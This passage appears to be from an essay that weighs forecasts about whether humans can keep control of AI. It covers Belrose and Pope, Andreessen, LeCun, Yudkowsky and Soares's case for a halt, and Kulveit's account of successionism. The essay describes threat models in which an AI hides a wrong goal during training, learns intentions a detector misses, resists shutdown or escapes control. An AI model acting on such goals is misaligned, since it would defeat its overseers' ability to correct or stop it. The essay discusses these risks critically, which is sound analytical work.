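Suppose that 200 organisations can build a very powerful AI, and that each has a 1-in-200 chance of letting one escape control. The chance that at least one escapes is then 63% (1 − 0.995^200). For the risk of a takeover to be only 1%, everyone else would have to defeat the escaped AI about 98 times out of 100. These numbers are invented, but they show that the overall risk can be large even if forecasters are right that each AI is very likely to be controllable.

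Belrose thinks the defenders would win because good humans have kept bad humans more or less under control for thousands of years, and she expects good AIs to do the same to bad ones. The historical record is mixed, since Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire with a few hundred Spaniards and many local allies. She also said that the 1% leaves out misuse. That makes sense for the question of whether AIs obey, but someone who wants to know whether humans will still be in charge in 2100 has to include it.

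As a fallback, Belrose and Pope argue that even if AIs think too fast for humans to supervise them, it will be easy to give them our values. That might well lead to a good future, but humans would not obviously stay in control. If AIs made every important decision, even kindly, AI succession would have happened. Readers reassured by the essay's title might want to know which of these futures Belrose and Pope are predicting.

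### What people may owe to AIs

*Some quick thoughts* quotes a line from the essay predicting that future AIs will have emotions and desires that deserve serious ethical consideration. This prediction is hard to reconcile with one of Pope's reasons for thinking that control will be easy. He had written earlier that researchers can lie to an AI, threaten it or alter its mind as they please because it has no rights, whereas an employer who put electrodes in his staff's brains to make them more devoted would go to prison.

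If AIs come to deserve consideration, people may decide that some of these methods are wrong and stop using them. Control would then become harder because people's values had changed. A forecaster can allow for this without letting her own wishes affect the forecast, since she is predicting what other people will do. Byrnes, for example, expects more and more people to feel that it is unethical to build only AIs that are subservient and have no aspirations of their own.

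However, people can give AIs consideration without giving them independence, just as laws against cruelty to animals let people keep their dogs on leads. Belrose and Pope's line is compatible with humans treating AIs well while continuing to command them, whereas Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, proposes giving AIs legal freedoms as an alternative to controlling them.

### Andreessen, LeCun and the meaning of optimism

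In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen describes AI as mathematics and code that people build, own, use and control (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2023). He thinks AI has no goals because it isn't alive, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster (reported in Fortune, 2023).

People who build or own a machine can still lose control of it, as when a car's brakes fail. A machine can also work against someone without being alive, as a chess program does when it takes an undefended queen. Belrose and Pope expect AIs to have desires, which Andreessen denies, but they reach the same conclusion as he does because they think developers can shape those desires.

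Yann LeCun, another winner of the Turing Award, made the same forecast for a third reason in August 2025, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. He proposed on LinkedIn that engineers build AI so that it can act only to complete objectives that people give it, within guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy. LeCun, like Byrnes, doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Byrnes concludes that evidence from language models may not apply to later AI, while LeCun sees a chance to design later AI safely. But his forecast is about machines that nobody has built, and it depends on engineers being able to turn "submission" and "empathy" into something a computer can follow, and on everyone who builds such machines doing so.

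These forecasts are about how AI systems will behave, and a person can be enthusiastic about progress without making any of them, as the founders of Mechanize are in their essay on inevitable automation. Andreessen is enthusiastic and also forecasts that AI will be easy to control. He wrote that the greatest risk of AI is that China, not the West, will come to dominate it, which is a reason to hurry whether or not AI is easy to control. This worry is consistent with his forecast, since an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would be most worrying in the hands of a hostile government. In a manifesto that October, he went further and described deaths that AI could have prevented, had people not held it back, as a form of murder. This moral claim about delay is not evidence that AI will obey.

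The word "optimist" obscures this distinction. In *The benefits and risks of optimism about AI safety*, a response to Belrose and Pope, the novelist Karl von Wendt treated optimism as a general attitude, one that had led him into many dead ends but was also behind all his successes. When he wants to found a company, he convinces himself that it will work. Belrose answered that she and Pope use the word for a belief that aligning AI with human values is easy, "along with a couple ethical/political values we espouse". Her answer clarifies that they don't mean a general attitude, but their definition still combines a belief with values, so someone might join the optimists for the values and then adopt the belief.

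Clark uses "technological optimist" in yet another sense, to mean someone who expects AI to match humans in all areas. A pessimist, in his usage, thinks this is impossible. Clark is an optimist by this definition, and he says he is afraid. LeCun's doubts about language models make him a pessimist about today's methods, but he is less worried than Clark about losing control.

### How liking a technology can make it seem safe

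Notes from Andreessen's firm, a16z (2023), on a podcast conversation with him list together his views that AI can greatly amplify human potential, that open markets, not regulation, should shape its future, and that fears of an existential catastrophe are misplaced. Someone could easily accept one of these views and reject the others, but people often accept all three. A possible explanation from psychology is the affect heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge both the risks and the benefits of a thing by how they feel about it overall.

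In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) noted that very risky activities tend to be useful, because people ban the ones that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to rate the things they consider most beneficial as the least risky. If the risk and benefit ratings both come from a single feeling, hurrying people should strengthen this pattern, since a feeling is quicker to consult than the facts.

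To test this, Finucane and colleagues asked 54 Australian psychology students to rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants. Some students had about five seconds for each rating and the rest had as long as they liked. With two extreme items left out, the average correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings was −0.45 under time pressure and −0.33 without it. The difference was in the predicted direction but only marginally statistically significant.

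A second experiment tested whether information about a technology's risk would change judgments of its benefit, and vice versa. Its four groups add up to 219 American students, though the paper elsewhere gives 213. The students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. Each group then read a short text about each technology, arguing that its risk was high, that its risk was low, that its benefit was high or that its benefit was low. Afterward, the students rated all three technologies again.

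The high-benefit text on nuclear power mentioned its independence from oil imports and its almost unlimited supply, and left out accidents and radiation. The average risk rating fell after the high-benefit text for all three technologies, though it should have stayed about the same if students had judged risk from the facts in front of them. The low-benefit texts raised the risk rating only for natural gas. Information about risk also changed judgments of benefit. After students read that nuclear power was low in risk, their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

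Many individual students didn't follow the pattern. Each text changed the judgment it was meant to change only half the time. When it did, the other judgment moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. Finucane and colleagues also didn't measure the students' feelings, and they accept that some students may have reached their answers by reasoning, for instance by assuming that a country would not rely on a very dangerous power source. But the basic finding seems sound, since *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, a replication with two larger studies, again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits.

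The same thing could happen with AI. A man reads that AI will cure his daughter's illness and comes to feel warmly about it. When someone asks him whether humans might lose control of AI, he relies on that feeling and answers that they probably won't, although he has learned nothing about control. The affect heuristic differs from desirability bias because it doesn't require him to want AI to be controllable. It can also make people more pessimistic about AI. An illustrator who hates AI for copying her drawings may come to think it both less useful and more likely to escape human control.

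But people also have a good reason to link AI's benefits with control. A robot that does what its owner asks is more useful than one that doesn't, so someone who expects control to be easy should expect larger benefits. The benefits of natural gas don't depend on its following instructions. To test whether feeling causes the link for AI, researchers would have to tell people only about AI's benefits and see whether their forecasts of control changed, allowing for what they believed beforehand.

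The experiments apply better to Andreessen than to Belrose and Pope. His essay lists many benefits of AI and addresses control with a comparison to a toaster. Belrose and Pope argue about control at length, and a feeling is less likely to determine the outcome of a long technical argument than a rating made in five seconds. It could still influence which objections they took seriously.

### Money as a reason for doubt

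Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and critics soon pointed this out. Fudzilla's *AI does not want to kill you claims venture capitalist* (2023) remarked that he had "coincidently" put money into the technology he called harmless. It also mentioned a toaster that had once nearly burnt a house down. This second objection is better because it is about machines and doesn't depend on Andreessen's finances.

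Andreessen makes the same charge against his opponents. In his essay on the a16z website, he divides people who want to restrict AI into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the cause, and "Bootleggers", who profit from the restrictions, as smugglers profited from the American ban on alcohol. He says anyone who takes a salary or a grant to spread panic about AI is probably a Bootlegger. An investor who profits from AI and tells people not to worry would probably also be a Bootlegger by that standard.

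An AI company's interests also don't clearly favour either forecast. Customers and regulators will be happier with a product they think is under control. But a company may also gain from frightening people if this leads to rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, as Andreessen suspects. A cynic could therefore attribute Clark's fear of what his own company is building to self-interest, as easily as if Clark had been confident.

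An argument that anyone can check should be judged on its merits. For example, researchers can train a network to have a hidden goal and test whether further training removes it, and the result will be the same whoever funds them. The interests of the person making a claim matter more when readers can't check it themselves. A company that reports only its own safety tests has a reason to leave out the embarrassing ones, so an outsider should ask to see them all.

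Readers can check the arguments behind the 1% figure one at a time, but no calculation leads from those arguments to 1% rather than 5% or 20%. Belrose and Pope reached the figure by judgment. Knowing how their earlier forecasts about AI turned out would be more useful for deciding how far to trust that judgment than knowing who paid them.

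## The forecast that AI cannot be controlled and must be stopped

Belrose and Pope put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at 1%, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think one is close to certain if anybody builds a superintelligence with present methods. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they urge governments to stop anyone from building one. They say they mean the title literally in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website. Soares told The Spectator that his best guess is that someone born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school. Unlike Sutton's "eventually", that forecast has a rough deadline, since children born in 2025 will finish high school in about 2043.

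### Why they expect control to fail

Yudkowsky gave his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The core of the argument is as follows:

1. An AI can be extremely intelligent and have almost any goal, so intelligence alone won't make it kind.
2. Whatever its goal, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off. An AI that didn't care about people would therefore have a reason to get rid of them.
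3. Developers can train an AI to behave well, but they don't know how to make it want what they want.
4. Once an AI is able to kill everyone, developers can't learn from a serious mistake, because they will be dead.

He sets a low standard for success, which is a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks control is possible in principle. If a textbook arrived from 100 years in the future, he thinks people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months.

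His doubts about training rely heavily on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, but humans invented contraception. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that a taste for sugar and fat led people to eat well until they invented Oreos. Similarly, he expects today's AIs to stop being helpful once they have new options.

MIRI's edited version of *AGI Ruin* also explains why an AI's abilities might survive a change of circumstances better than its good behaviour. An AI with false beliefs makes mistakes, and training corrects them. But an AI with the wrong goal may behave perfectly in training, like the clerk who works hard to get the key to the safe, so training has nothing to correct.

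If developers look inside the network for bad intentions and train the AI until their detector stops finding any, they may only be teaching it to have intentions that the detector misses. They could also try to build an AI that lets people switch it off, but MIRI looked for a coherent formula for such an agent and didn't find one. A robot that fetches coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

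The comparison with evolution is a single case. Belrose and Pope could add that natural selection shaped brains only indirectly, through genes, whereas developers adjust every connection in a network directly. Yudkowsky predicted that people would "perhaps rationalize" reasons to ignore the comparison, which accuses them of motivated reasoning without answering them. He also argued, more convincingly, that evolution is the only known process that has produced general intelligence, so anyone who sets it aside should offer another case. But having only one case should leave us unsure what training would do to a superintelligence, so it doesn't justify near-certainty that training would fail.

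The forecast also depends heavily on how much experience with weaker AIs applies to stronger ones. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker AIs, but thinks tests on them will miss some problems that appear only once an AI could defeat humanity. If AIs improve gradually, though, some will probably try to escape human control before they are able to succeed, and developers can learn from those attempts. Yudkowsky expects sudden gains that break several safeguards at once, so his case is weaker the slower the gains turn out to be.

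His forecast also assumes that no breakthrough will arrive in time. A reader commenting on the *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* by MIRI (2024) objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to the problem. The reader pointed out that physicists spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein changed the concepts, and then progress came quickly. This is a good reason to fund more people with odd ideas, but not to build a superintelligence before one of those ideas has worked.

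### "Death With Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He opened by saying that survival was unattainable, so people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He ended by teasing readers who hoped the post was an April Fool's joke, but he made much the same forecast in *AGI Ruin* that June.

The opening sounds like resignation, and it resembles the step from "nobody can stop it" to "nobody should try". But Yudkowsky then defines dignity as a measure of humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and each doubling of the odds earns one point, or "bit", of dignity:

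bits gained = log₂(new odds ÷ old odds)

Doubling the odds adds one bit whether it raises humanity's chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000 or from 50% to 67%. Someone who counts bits can therefore see progress in the first case, where someone who counts percentage points would see almost none.

By this definition, people gain dignity only by making survival more likely, so Yudkowsky is arguing for continued effort. When an imagined reader asks whether dignity means accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle, he answers, "Don't be ridiculous," because giving up wouldn't improve the odds. He also says that if he regrets the death of his planet, then he regrets it. He still hates the outcome he expects, which is the opposite of coming to approve of something because it seems inevitable.

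In the post, he does recommend a little less effort for himself. He says he worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, and is now taking some time off. That makes sense if he cares about the chance of survival, since an equally successful year of work would have raised it by 17 percentage points then and would raise it by a tenth of a point now. It makes less sense if he cares about bits, since he would gain the same number in either year. So he seems to use log odds to keep up morale, while still using ordinary probabilities to decide how hard to work.

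*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* likewise treats the post as a remedy for despair, since people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of success often do nothing. Ladish replies in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that the remedy would make him feel worse. He finds talk of dying demotivating, though he doesn't dispute the aim of raising the log odds. His alternative comes from card games, where a losing player's "outs" are the cards that could still win the game.

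A player can play to her outs without believing that the right card is coming. Yudkowsky worries about people who start to believe it. He warns against backing a clever scheme on the grounds that everyone is doomed if it fails, because people who reason this way tend to do it repeatedly, and five independent assumptions that are each 20% likely have only about a 1-in-3,000 chance of all being true. He is warning his own side against wishful thinking, and doesn't discuss the danger that people could become too gloomy in the same way, by assuming one convenient disaster after another.

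### From "nobody will listen" to a treaty

In 2022 Yudkowsky was almost as pessimistic about stopping AI as about controlling it. In his April post, he wrote that nobody would listen to warnings in the end. He thought that even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. *AGI Ruin* says that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. It also predicts that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

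He thought the solution was a "pivotal act", in which the first developers to control a powerful AI would use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous one. He gave the example of destroying all the world's advanced AI chips, though he said he didn't advocate this. So in 2022 he thought stopping AI development would require an AI that people could control, and he didn't expect anyone to have one in time.

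By March 2023 he was asking governments to stop AI development. In an article for *Time*, which *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) excerpts, he wrote that making superintelligence safe could easily take 30 years, so a six-month pause would not be enough. According to MIRI's update, he instead wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on new large training runs, under an international agreement with real enforcement powers. If governments won't agree to that yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development later.

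MIRI says it made the change because it had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had responded better than it expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) says this left the organization more hopeful, "relatively speaking", about agreements between governments.

Despair about technical solutions is a reason to seek a treaty, but it doesn't make one more likely to succeed. The public response, however, is evidence that one could succeed. Yudkowsky's *Time* article was the magazine's most-read page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. This shows that politicians were willing to listen, but not that they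 would ban anything.

MIRI wrote in its update that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan it knows of looks worse. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) wrote that without an international suspension of frontier AI research, an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely. Scher and colleagues, who proposed the detailed agreement in 2025, admit that the political will for it does not yet exist.

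The book's website is more hopeful. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* answers "Not if they understand the threat". Leaders who expected superintelligence to kill them and their children would, it says, keep to a ban and help enforce it, by military force if necessary. But if they thought AI had a 95% chance of making them rich and powerful and a 5% chance of killing everyone, the page says some country might be reckless enough to go ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares's hope that AI can be stopped therefore depends partly on whether other people share their pessimism about controlling it.

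The page compares this with nuclear weapons, which even North Korea has not used against its enemies, because its leaders know that nobody would win. But North Korea did build them, in defiance of international law. Yudkowsky and Soares think that building a superintelligence, unlike building a bomb, would kill everyone, so a ban on AI would have to prevent construction, which the ban on nuclear weapons failed to do in North Korea. They could reply that North Korea would not have built a bomb that was certain to explode during construction. That reply is fair if North Korea's leaders believe the forecast, but persuading them may be the hard part.

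Neither author wants the halt to last forever. MIRI's update says that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people should first make themselves smarter, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave the technical problem to these improved humans. They say in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* that backing off for now is also the best way to make the distant future go well. They could therefore welcome some of what Faggella hopes for. They disagree with him largely about what companies would build if they went ahead today.

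### Motives that critics allege

Critics have suggested several reasons, apart from the evidence, why someone might believe this forecast. One, attributed to the economist Tyler Cowen, is that people enjoy having secret and important knowledge. Yudkowsky's April post gives this some support, since it mentions how the chances look "to the last sane people", a group in which he presumably includes himself. But he and Soares have also tried to make their view widely known by publishing a popular book and calling for a march. A person might still enjoy having known first, but people who reject the forecast might similarly enjoy thinking that they alone have seen through a panic.

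Belief in doom may also signal membership in a community. From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI helped create the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear thinking and in threats to human survival. Anyone with friends, colleagues and perhaps a spouse in that network could risk those relationships by deciding that AI is safe after all. Membership can't be the whole explanation, because outsiders such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, have also warned of extinction. But the statement they signed is only that the risk deserves priority. Someone who put the risk at 5% could sign it, so their support does little to explain or defend an estimate near 100%.

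"Here's the Exit", a LessWrong essay by Valentine, suggests that some people are already anxious and attach their anxiety to AI. This surely happens, as it does with illness and nuclear war. But the belief can also cause the anxiety, since someone convinced that his children will die has good reason to be anxious. If a person's estimate of the risk falls when they feel better for unrelated reasons, that is some evidence that anxiety was raising it. Even then, a frightened person may have found a good argument while looking for something to fear.

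If a gloomy temperament explained someone's forecast about AI, that person would probably be gloomy about other subjects too. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they are more enthusiastic than most people about nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. This is a good answer to the charge of general pessimism, but it doesn't rule out motives that apply only to AI.

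Money is one such motive, as Andreessen suggested with his talk of Bootleggers. MIRI would have trouble raising funds if donors thought AI was safe. But donors also like to hear that the research they fund is working, and MIRI's update repeats an earlier admission that the research push it began in 2017 had "largely failed". *AGI Ruin* says that almost everyone else in the field picks problems on which they can appear to succeed, because that gets them published and funded. So a need for money can better explain why someone calls AI dangerous but manageable than why someone calls the problem nearly hopeless.

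Near-certainty may also be a comfort. Someone who thinks his work could make the difference between survival and extinction will find it hard to rest. If he thinks everyone will die whatever he does, he can stop blaming himself. In the April post, Yudkowsky makes a similar point, saying that if the world is ending and he can't stop it, "I can afford to be a little kind to myself". He presents the relief as a result of his forecast, and there is no particular reason to doubt him, but relief also makes a forecast harder to give up.

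### Two routes to pessimism that need no wish

People can also become too pessimistic without wanting the forecast to be true. In the 1980s the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described defensive pessimism, a way of managing anxiety before a risky task. For example, a student with excellent marks tells herself she will fail, imagines everything that could go wrong, and prepares for each possibility. In one of their experiments, defensive pessimists did worse after someone pointed out that they would probably do well.

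Defensive pessimism can help a student prepare for an exam, but her prediction is not a reliable guide to her mark. Similarly, AI researchers who look for every way a safeguard could fail are doing their job properly, but the habit might also make them expect failure more often than they should. The student's past marks would show whether she is too pessimistic, whereas there are no past superintelligences to check the researchers' forecasts against. Yudkowsky would reject the suggestion that his forecast is defensive pessimism, since he tells readers to decide what is true without letting any other consideration in. He intends his talk of dignity to help people cope with the forecast, not arrive at it.

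The other route is guarding against the worse error. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast is better than one that misses a fire, so manufacturers set alarms to react to very little smoke. People should leave the building when the alarm sounds, even if they think it's probably toast. The mistake is to infer that there is probably a fire from the fact that leaving is sensible.

The same reasoning applies to a halt. Let p be the chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, L the loss if it did, and C the cost of a halt that would remove the danger. The halt is worthwhile if

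p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

Suppose that L is eight billion lives, and that the halt would cause 80 million deaths by delaying medical cures. The threshold is then 80 million divided by eight billion, or 1%. If p is 10%, going ahead would cause 800 million deaths in expectation, ten times as many as halting. The case for the halt would be overwhelming, even though humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving without it. The size of L lowers the threshold for acting, but it is not evidence about p.

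Exaggerating p, the probability that a superintelligence would kill everyone, can lead to the wrong decision, even if the aim is to make people more careful. Suppose a country is about to build a superintelligence in breach of the treaty, and only an air strike could stop it. The strike has a 30% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill four billion people, an expected loss of 1.2 billion lives. If p is 10%, doing nothing loses 800 million of the world's eight billion people in expectation, so the allies should not attack. But if they have rounded p up to 90% to be on the safe side, doing nothing seems to lose 7.2 billion, and they will attack.

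These numbers are invented, but both halves of the example matter to MIRI's case. Scher and colleagues ask how governments should respond if the chance of extinction is "only" 10%, and the calculation suggests that they should still be willing to give up a great deal for a halt. The preamble to the book's draft treaty accordingly says that the measures will "reduce the chance" of extinction, which a government could accept without agreeing that extinction is nearly certain. But a 10% chance might not be enough to hold every country to the treaty, given what the book's website says about a 5% risk. It would also justify much less military force than a 90% chance would.

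### Whether the need for a halt affects the forecasts

Wanting a halt could have distorted Yudkowsky and Soares's judgement in two ways. They might overestimate how feasible a halt is because they think the world needs one, or underestimate the chance of controlling AI because a lower chance makes a halt more urgent. The order in which Yudkowsky and MIRI reached their views helps somewhat in testing whether this happened.

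| | On control | On stopping development | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Greater intelligence would bring greater morality | Saw no reason to stop it | Build superintelligence as fast as possible |
| 2022 | Control would almost certainly fail with present methods | Restraint by the leading companies would only delay disaster | Keep raising the odds of survival |
| 2023 | Even less hope of a technical solution in time | Very unlikely, but the best remaining chance | A worldwide ban on large training runs |
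| 2025 | Everyone would die | Feasible if world leaders understood the danger | A treaty, with force as a last resort |

According to MIRI's update, Yudkowsky helped found it in 2000 to speed up AI, and by about 2003 he had concluded that he was completely wrong about intelligence and morality. So he badly wanted superintelligence to arrive when he began to doubt that it would be safe. By 2022 he was close to certain that control would fail, but he still wasn't calling for a halt. A wish for a halt can't easily explain views he held before he campaigned for one. His gloom in 2022 also did little to create urgency, since it left some readers, like Ladish, demotivated. A campaigner would have done better to say that the danger was grave but people could still avert it.

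Since 2023, the forecast that AI cannot be controlled and the campaign to stop it have depended on each other. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that warnings about milder dangers, such as terrorists using chatbots to make weapons, have not led to any measures that would prevent superintelligence. They conclude that people won't stop the race unless they know it is suicidal. This gives them a reason to say what they already believe, but it also means that admitting the risk might be only 20% would now damage their cause, when in 2022 it would not have.

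One defender of MIRI said in the comments on its update that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he thought researchers could solve the problem in time. His recommendation depends on his forecast, as it should. If there is ever good news about control, MIRI's response will show whether it revises its forecast or only its argument for that forecast.

The update's "very unlikely" shows little sign of wishful thinking about whether a halt is feasible, but the book's website shows more. In the April post Yudkowsky wrote that people don't suddenly become more reasonable when they are scared, yet three years later he and Soares were relying on frightened leaders to keep a treaty. The two views are partly compatible, because banning superintelligence takes less skill than making it safe. But Yudkowsky also wrote in the April post that an untested plan in a difficult field has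 no chance in real life if it seems 40% likely to work. An unprecedented treaty that every major power must enforce for decades is such a plan. The website says that stopping the race isn't unrealistic if world leaders come to believe in the danger, which is a gentler standard than Yudkowsky applies to other people's plans for controlling AI.

A similar question arises about how the two of them treat new evidence about control. They say that warning signs from current AIs are mounting, but also that these AIs' helpfulness probably won't last. Good behaviour can be much weaker evidence against their forecast than bad behaviour is for it, so they could weigh both correctly and still seem to count only the bad. Suppose someone thinks control is equally likely to be hard or easy, and expects a certain test to reveal an alarming act 10% of the time if it is hard and 1% of the time if it is easy.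 If the AI does something alarming, she should raise her estimate that control is hard from 50% to 91% (0.10 ÷ 0.11). If it behaves well, she should lower it to about 48% (0.90 ÷ 1.89).

So it can be reasonable to react strongly to a bad result and only slightly to a good one. But a good result should still lower the estimate a little, and small reductions add up. After 20 independent tests without an alarming act, her estimate should have fallen from 50% to about 13%. Yudkowsky could object that a clever AI would behave well in all 20 tests, or that the tests are too similar to count separately, and either point would make the fall smaller. People who forecast that AI cannot be controlled would also have to say how often they expected alarming acts if control were easy, because an incident like those of 2026 supports their forecast only to the extent that it was less likely in that case.

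## Jan Kulveit's psychological explanation of successionism

Opponents of successionism have looked for hidden motives in people who welcome AI succession, as critics have with Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. In October 2025 the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argued in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that successionism can spread because it eases the pain. Memetics is the study of how ideas spread, by analogy with genes. Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "false and dangerous", but most of his post is about why they might spread, whether or not they are true.

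### Cognitive dissonance

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they do. The psychologist Leon Festinger, who introduced the idea in 1957, gave the example of a smoker who learns that smoking is bad for him. He can quit, or decide that the danger is exaggerated. In one experiment, Festinger and Merrill Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task was fun. Students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who got $20. The usual explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who had lied for $1 felt better if they decided that the task had been quite enjoyable and they had hardly lied.

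Kulveit describes dissonance in terms of predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and tries to reduce its errors. He treats dissonance as a conflict between two of the brain's models of the world. A reader who recommended the post objected in the comments that the conflict seems to be between a prediction and a desire, since people want to be on the right side of history. The reader's account fits most of Kulveit's examples better, and it suggests that a person can remove the conflict by changing either the prediction or the desire.

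### Five sources of tension

Kulveit lists five tensions that AI creates:

- People who build AI mostly know the argument that humans may not stay in control of much more powerful minds. They speed up AI anyway, and hardly anyone wants to be the villain of their own story.
- People value being useful and creative, and superior AI would make many of their achievements matter less. The prospect makes them sad.
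- A catastrophe that destroyed everything of value is dreadful to think about, so people are tempted to play it down or to see it in a better light.
- People want to be on the winning side, which pushes them to embrace whatever seems inevitable.
- For centuries, new technology has generally made life better. That lesson clashes with warnings about AI.

Successionism removes all these tensions, because people who believe it can see themselves as heroes for working on AI, as being on the right side of history, and as heading toward a good future. If the replacement of humanity is good, there is less reason to grieve over it or to doubt that progress helps. If it is heroic, an engineer who brings it about is the parent of a better species. If it is inevitable, she has joined the winning side, and nobody can blame her for something that would have happened without her. Heroism and inevitability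 don't fit together well, because it is hard to be a hero for causing something that would have happened anyway, but a person can take comfort in each at different times.

In Kulveit's account, the successionist story can emerge without anyone deliberately inventing it, because people constantly recombine old ideas and the combinations that relieve a common tension spread. He identifies these ideas as contempt for humanity, claims about the moral worth of AIs, talk of inevitability and admiration for power, and quotes Sutton, Verdon and the founders of Mechanize, among others. Chatbots can also spread such ideas, he writes, and one that persuades its users that it is conscious may gain their protection. But because companies want their chatbots to seem harmless, he expects chatbots mostly to spread softer talk of partnership and cosmic evolution. His later post *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa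 Prophecies* calls cultural evolution that runs on AI an existential risk.

Kulveit predicts that the tension will be strongest when AGI is near and among people socially close to those building it. Festinger's experiment complicates this prediction, because engineers with very high salaries already have an obvious reason for doing their work and so should feel less need to find a nobler one. Kulveit could answer that money is little comfort to someone who fears he is helping to end the world.

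### From expecting to lose control to approving of it

Suppose a woman expects humans to lose control of AI and hates the thought. She can resolve the conflict by deciding that loss of control is less likely, which would be desirability bias. Or she can keep her forecast and come to approve of the outcome because she expects it, which is rationalization of the inevitable. Kulveit's theory therefore gives a motive for the slide from "we will lose control" to "we should lose control".

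If, as Kunda's work suggests, people can believe only what they can make a decent case for, strong evidence that AI control will fail makes that forecast hard to change. A person's values may then be easier to change, since no experiment can refute them. On this view, approval of succession should be most common among people who are surest that it is coming.

One reader of the post compared this with how people cope with death. Some accept it as unavoidable, some avoid the subject, and some decide it is good because it gives life meaning. The reader called all three distortions and cited Yudkowsky's remark that people hit on the head with a baseball bat every week would start saying it built character. Another reader objected that accepting death is accurate, because everyone dies. That objection is right about acceptance but doesn't extend to approval, since a dying man can make his will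 without believing that his death is good.

Kulveit also accuses successionists of claiming that the kinds of succession likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good, then retreating when challenged to the weaker claim that some form of succession may one day be desirable. Many of their opponents could accept the weaker claim. His theory would explain the appeal of the stronger one, since people frightened of the AI that companies are building now get no comfort from hearing that a better one might be welcome in the distant future.

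### More popular ways to feel better

Kulveit calls successionism a "less common but unsurprising" result of the tension. More common justifications include "it's better if the good guys develop AGI", the belief that safety researchers need to be close to the action, and "the risk is not that high".

Other reassuring stories offer much of the same comfort and are easier to admit to. An engineer who believes that her company is the careful one can feel like a hero without telling her family that humanity should make way for machines. The tension may explain why she wants a reassuring story, but it doesn't explain why a few of her colleagues choose successionism when most don't. Those few may have unusual values, or may have heard an argument that persuaded them.

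Kulveit could strengthen his theory by pointing out that the popular justifications depend on facts that might change. People would find it harder to believe that "the risk is not that high" if AI systems started escaping from their developers, or that they are "the good guys" if their company behaved badly or fell behind. They could still believe in successionism in either case. If Kulveit is right, people who lose faith in the popular justifications should turn to successionism more often than people who never relied on them. But they might instead resign, which would remove their guilt about building AI without changing their values.

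### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, agreed in a comment on Kulveit's post that the forces that spread ideas are powerful and underrated. But he thought the post was probably a small step backwards, because it mixed a general theory with an attack on one group. He said it is bad form to psychologise political opponents before answering their arguments. He would have preferred a neutral account of how ideologies spread, then a rebuttal of successionism, and then an explanation of why people believe it.

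Kulveit answers successionists in an appendix of nine short points. He argues, for example, that humans could become far wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand over to AI. He also argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would probably require force or trickery. These are serious arguments, but he gives each only a few sentences, after a long explanation of why his opponents disagree.

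Ngo also said that someone could write much the same post about AI safety. A person who has spent ten years warning about AI, for example, also wants to be a hero and might look foolish if AI turned out to be safe. Ngo described Kulveit's theory as a new weapon for one side, more sophisticated than "calling doomers neurotic". Another reader disagreed strongly, arguing that people in the AI industry who openly want to replace humanity are a danger to it. That danger is a reason to oppose them, but it doesn't show how they came to their views.

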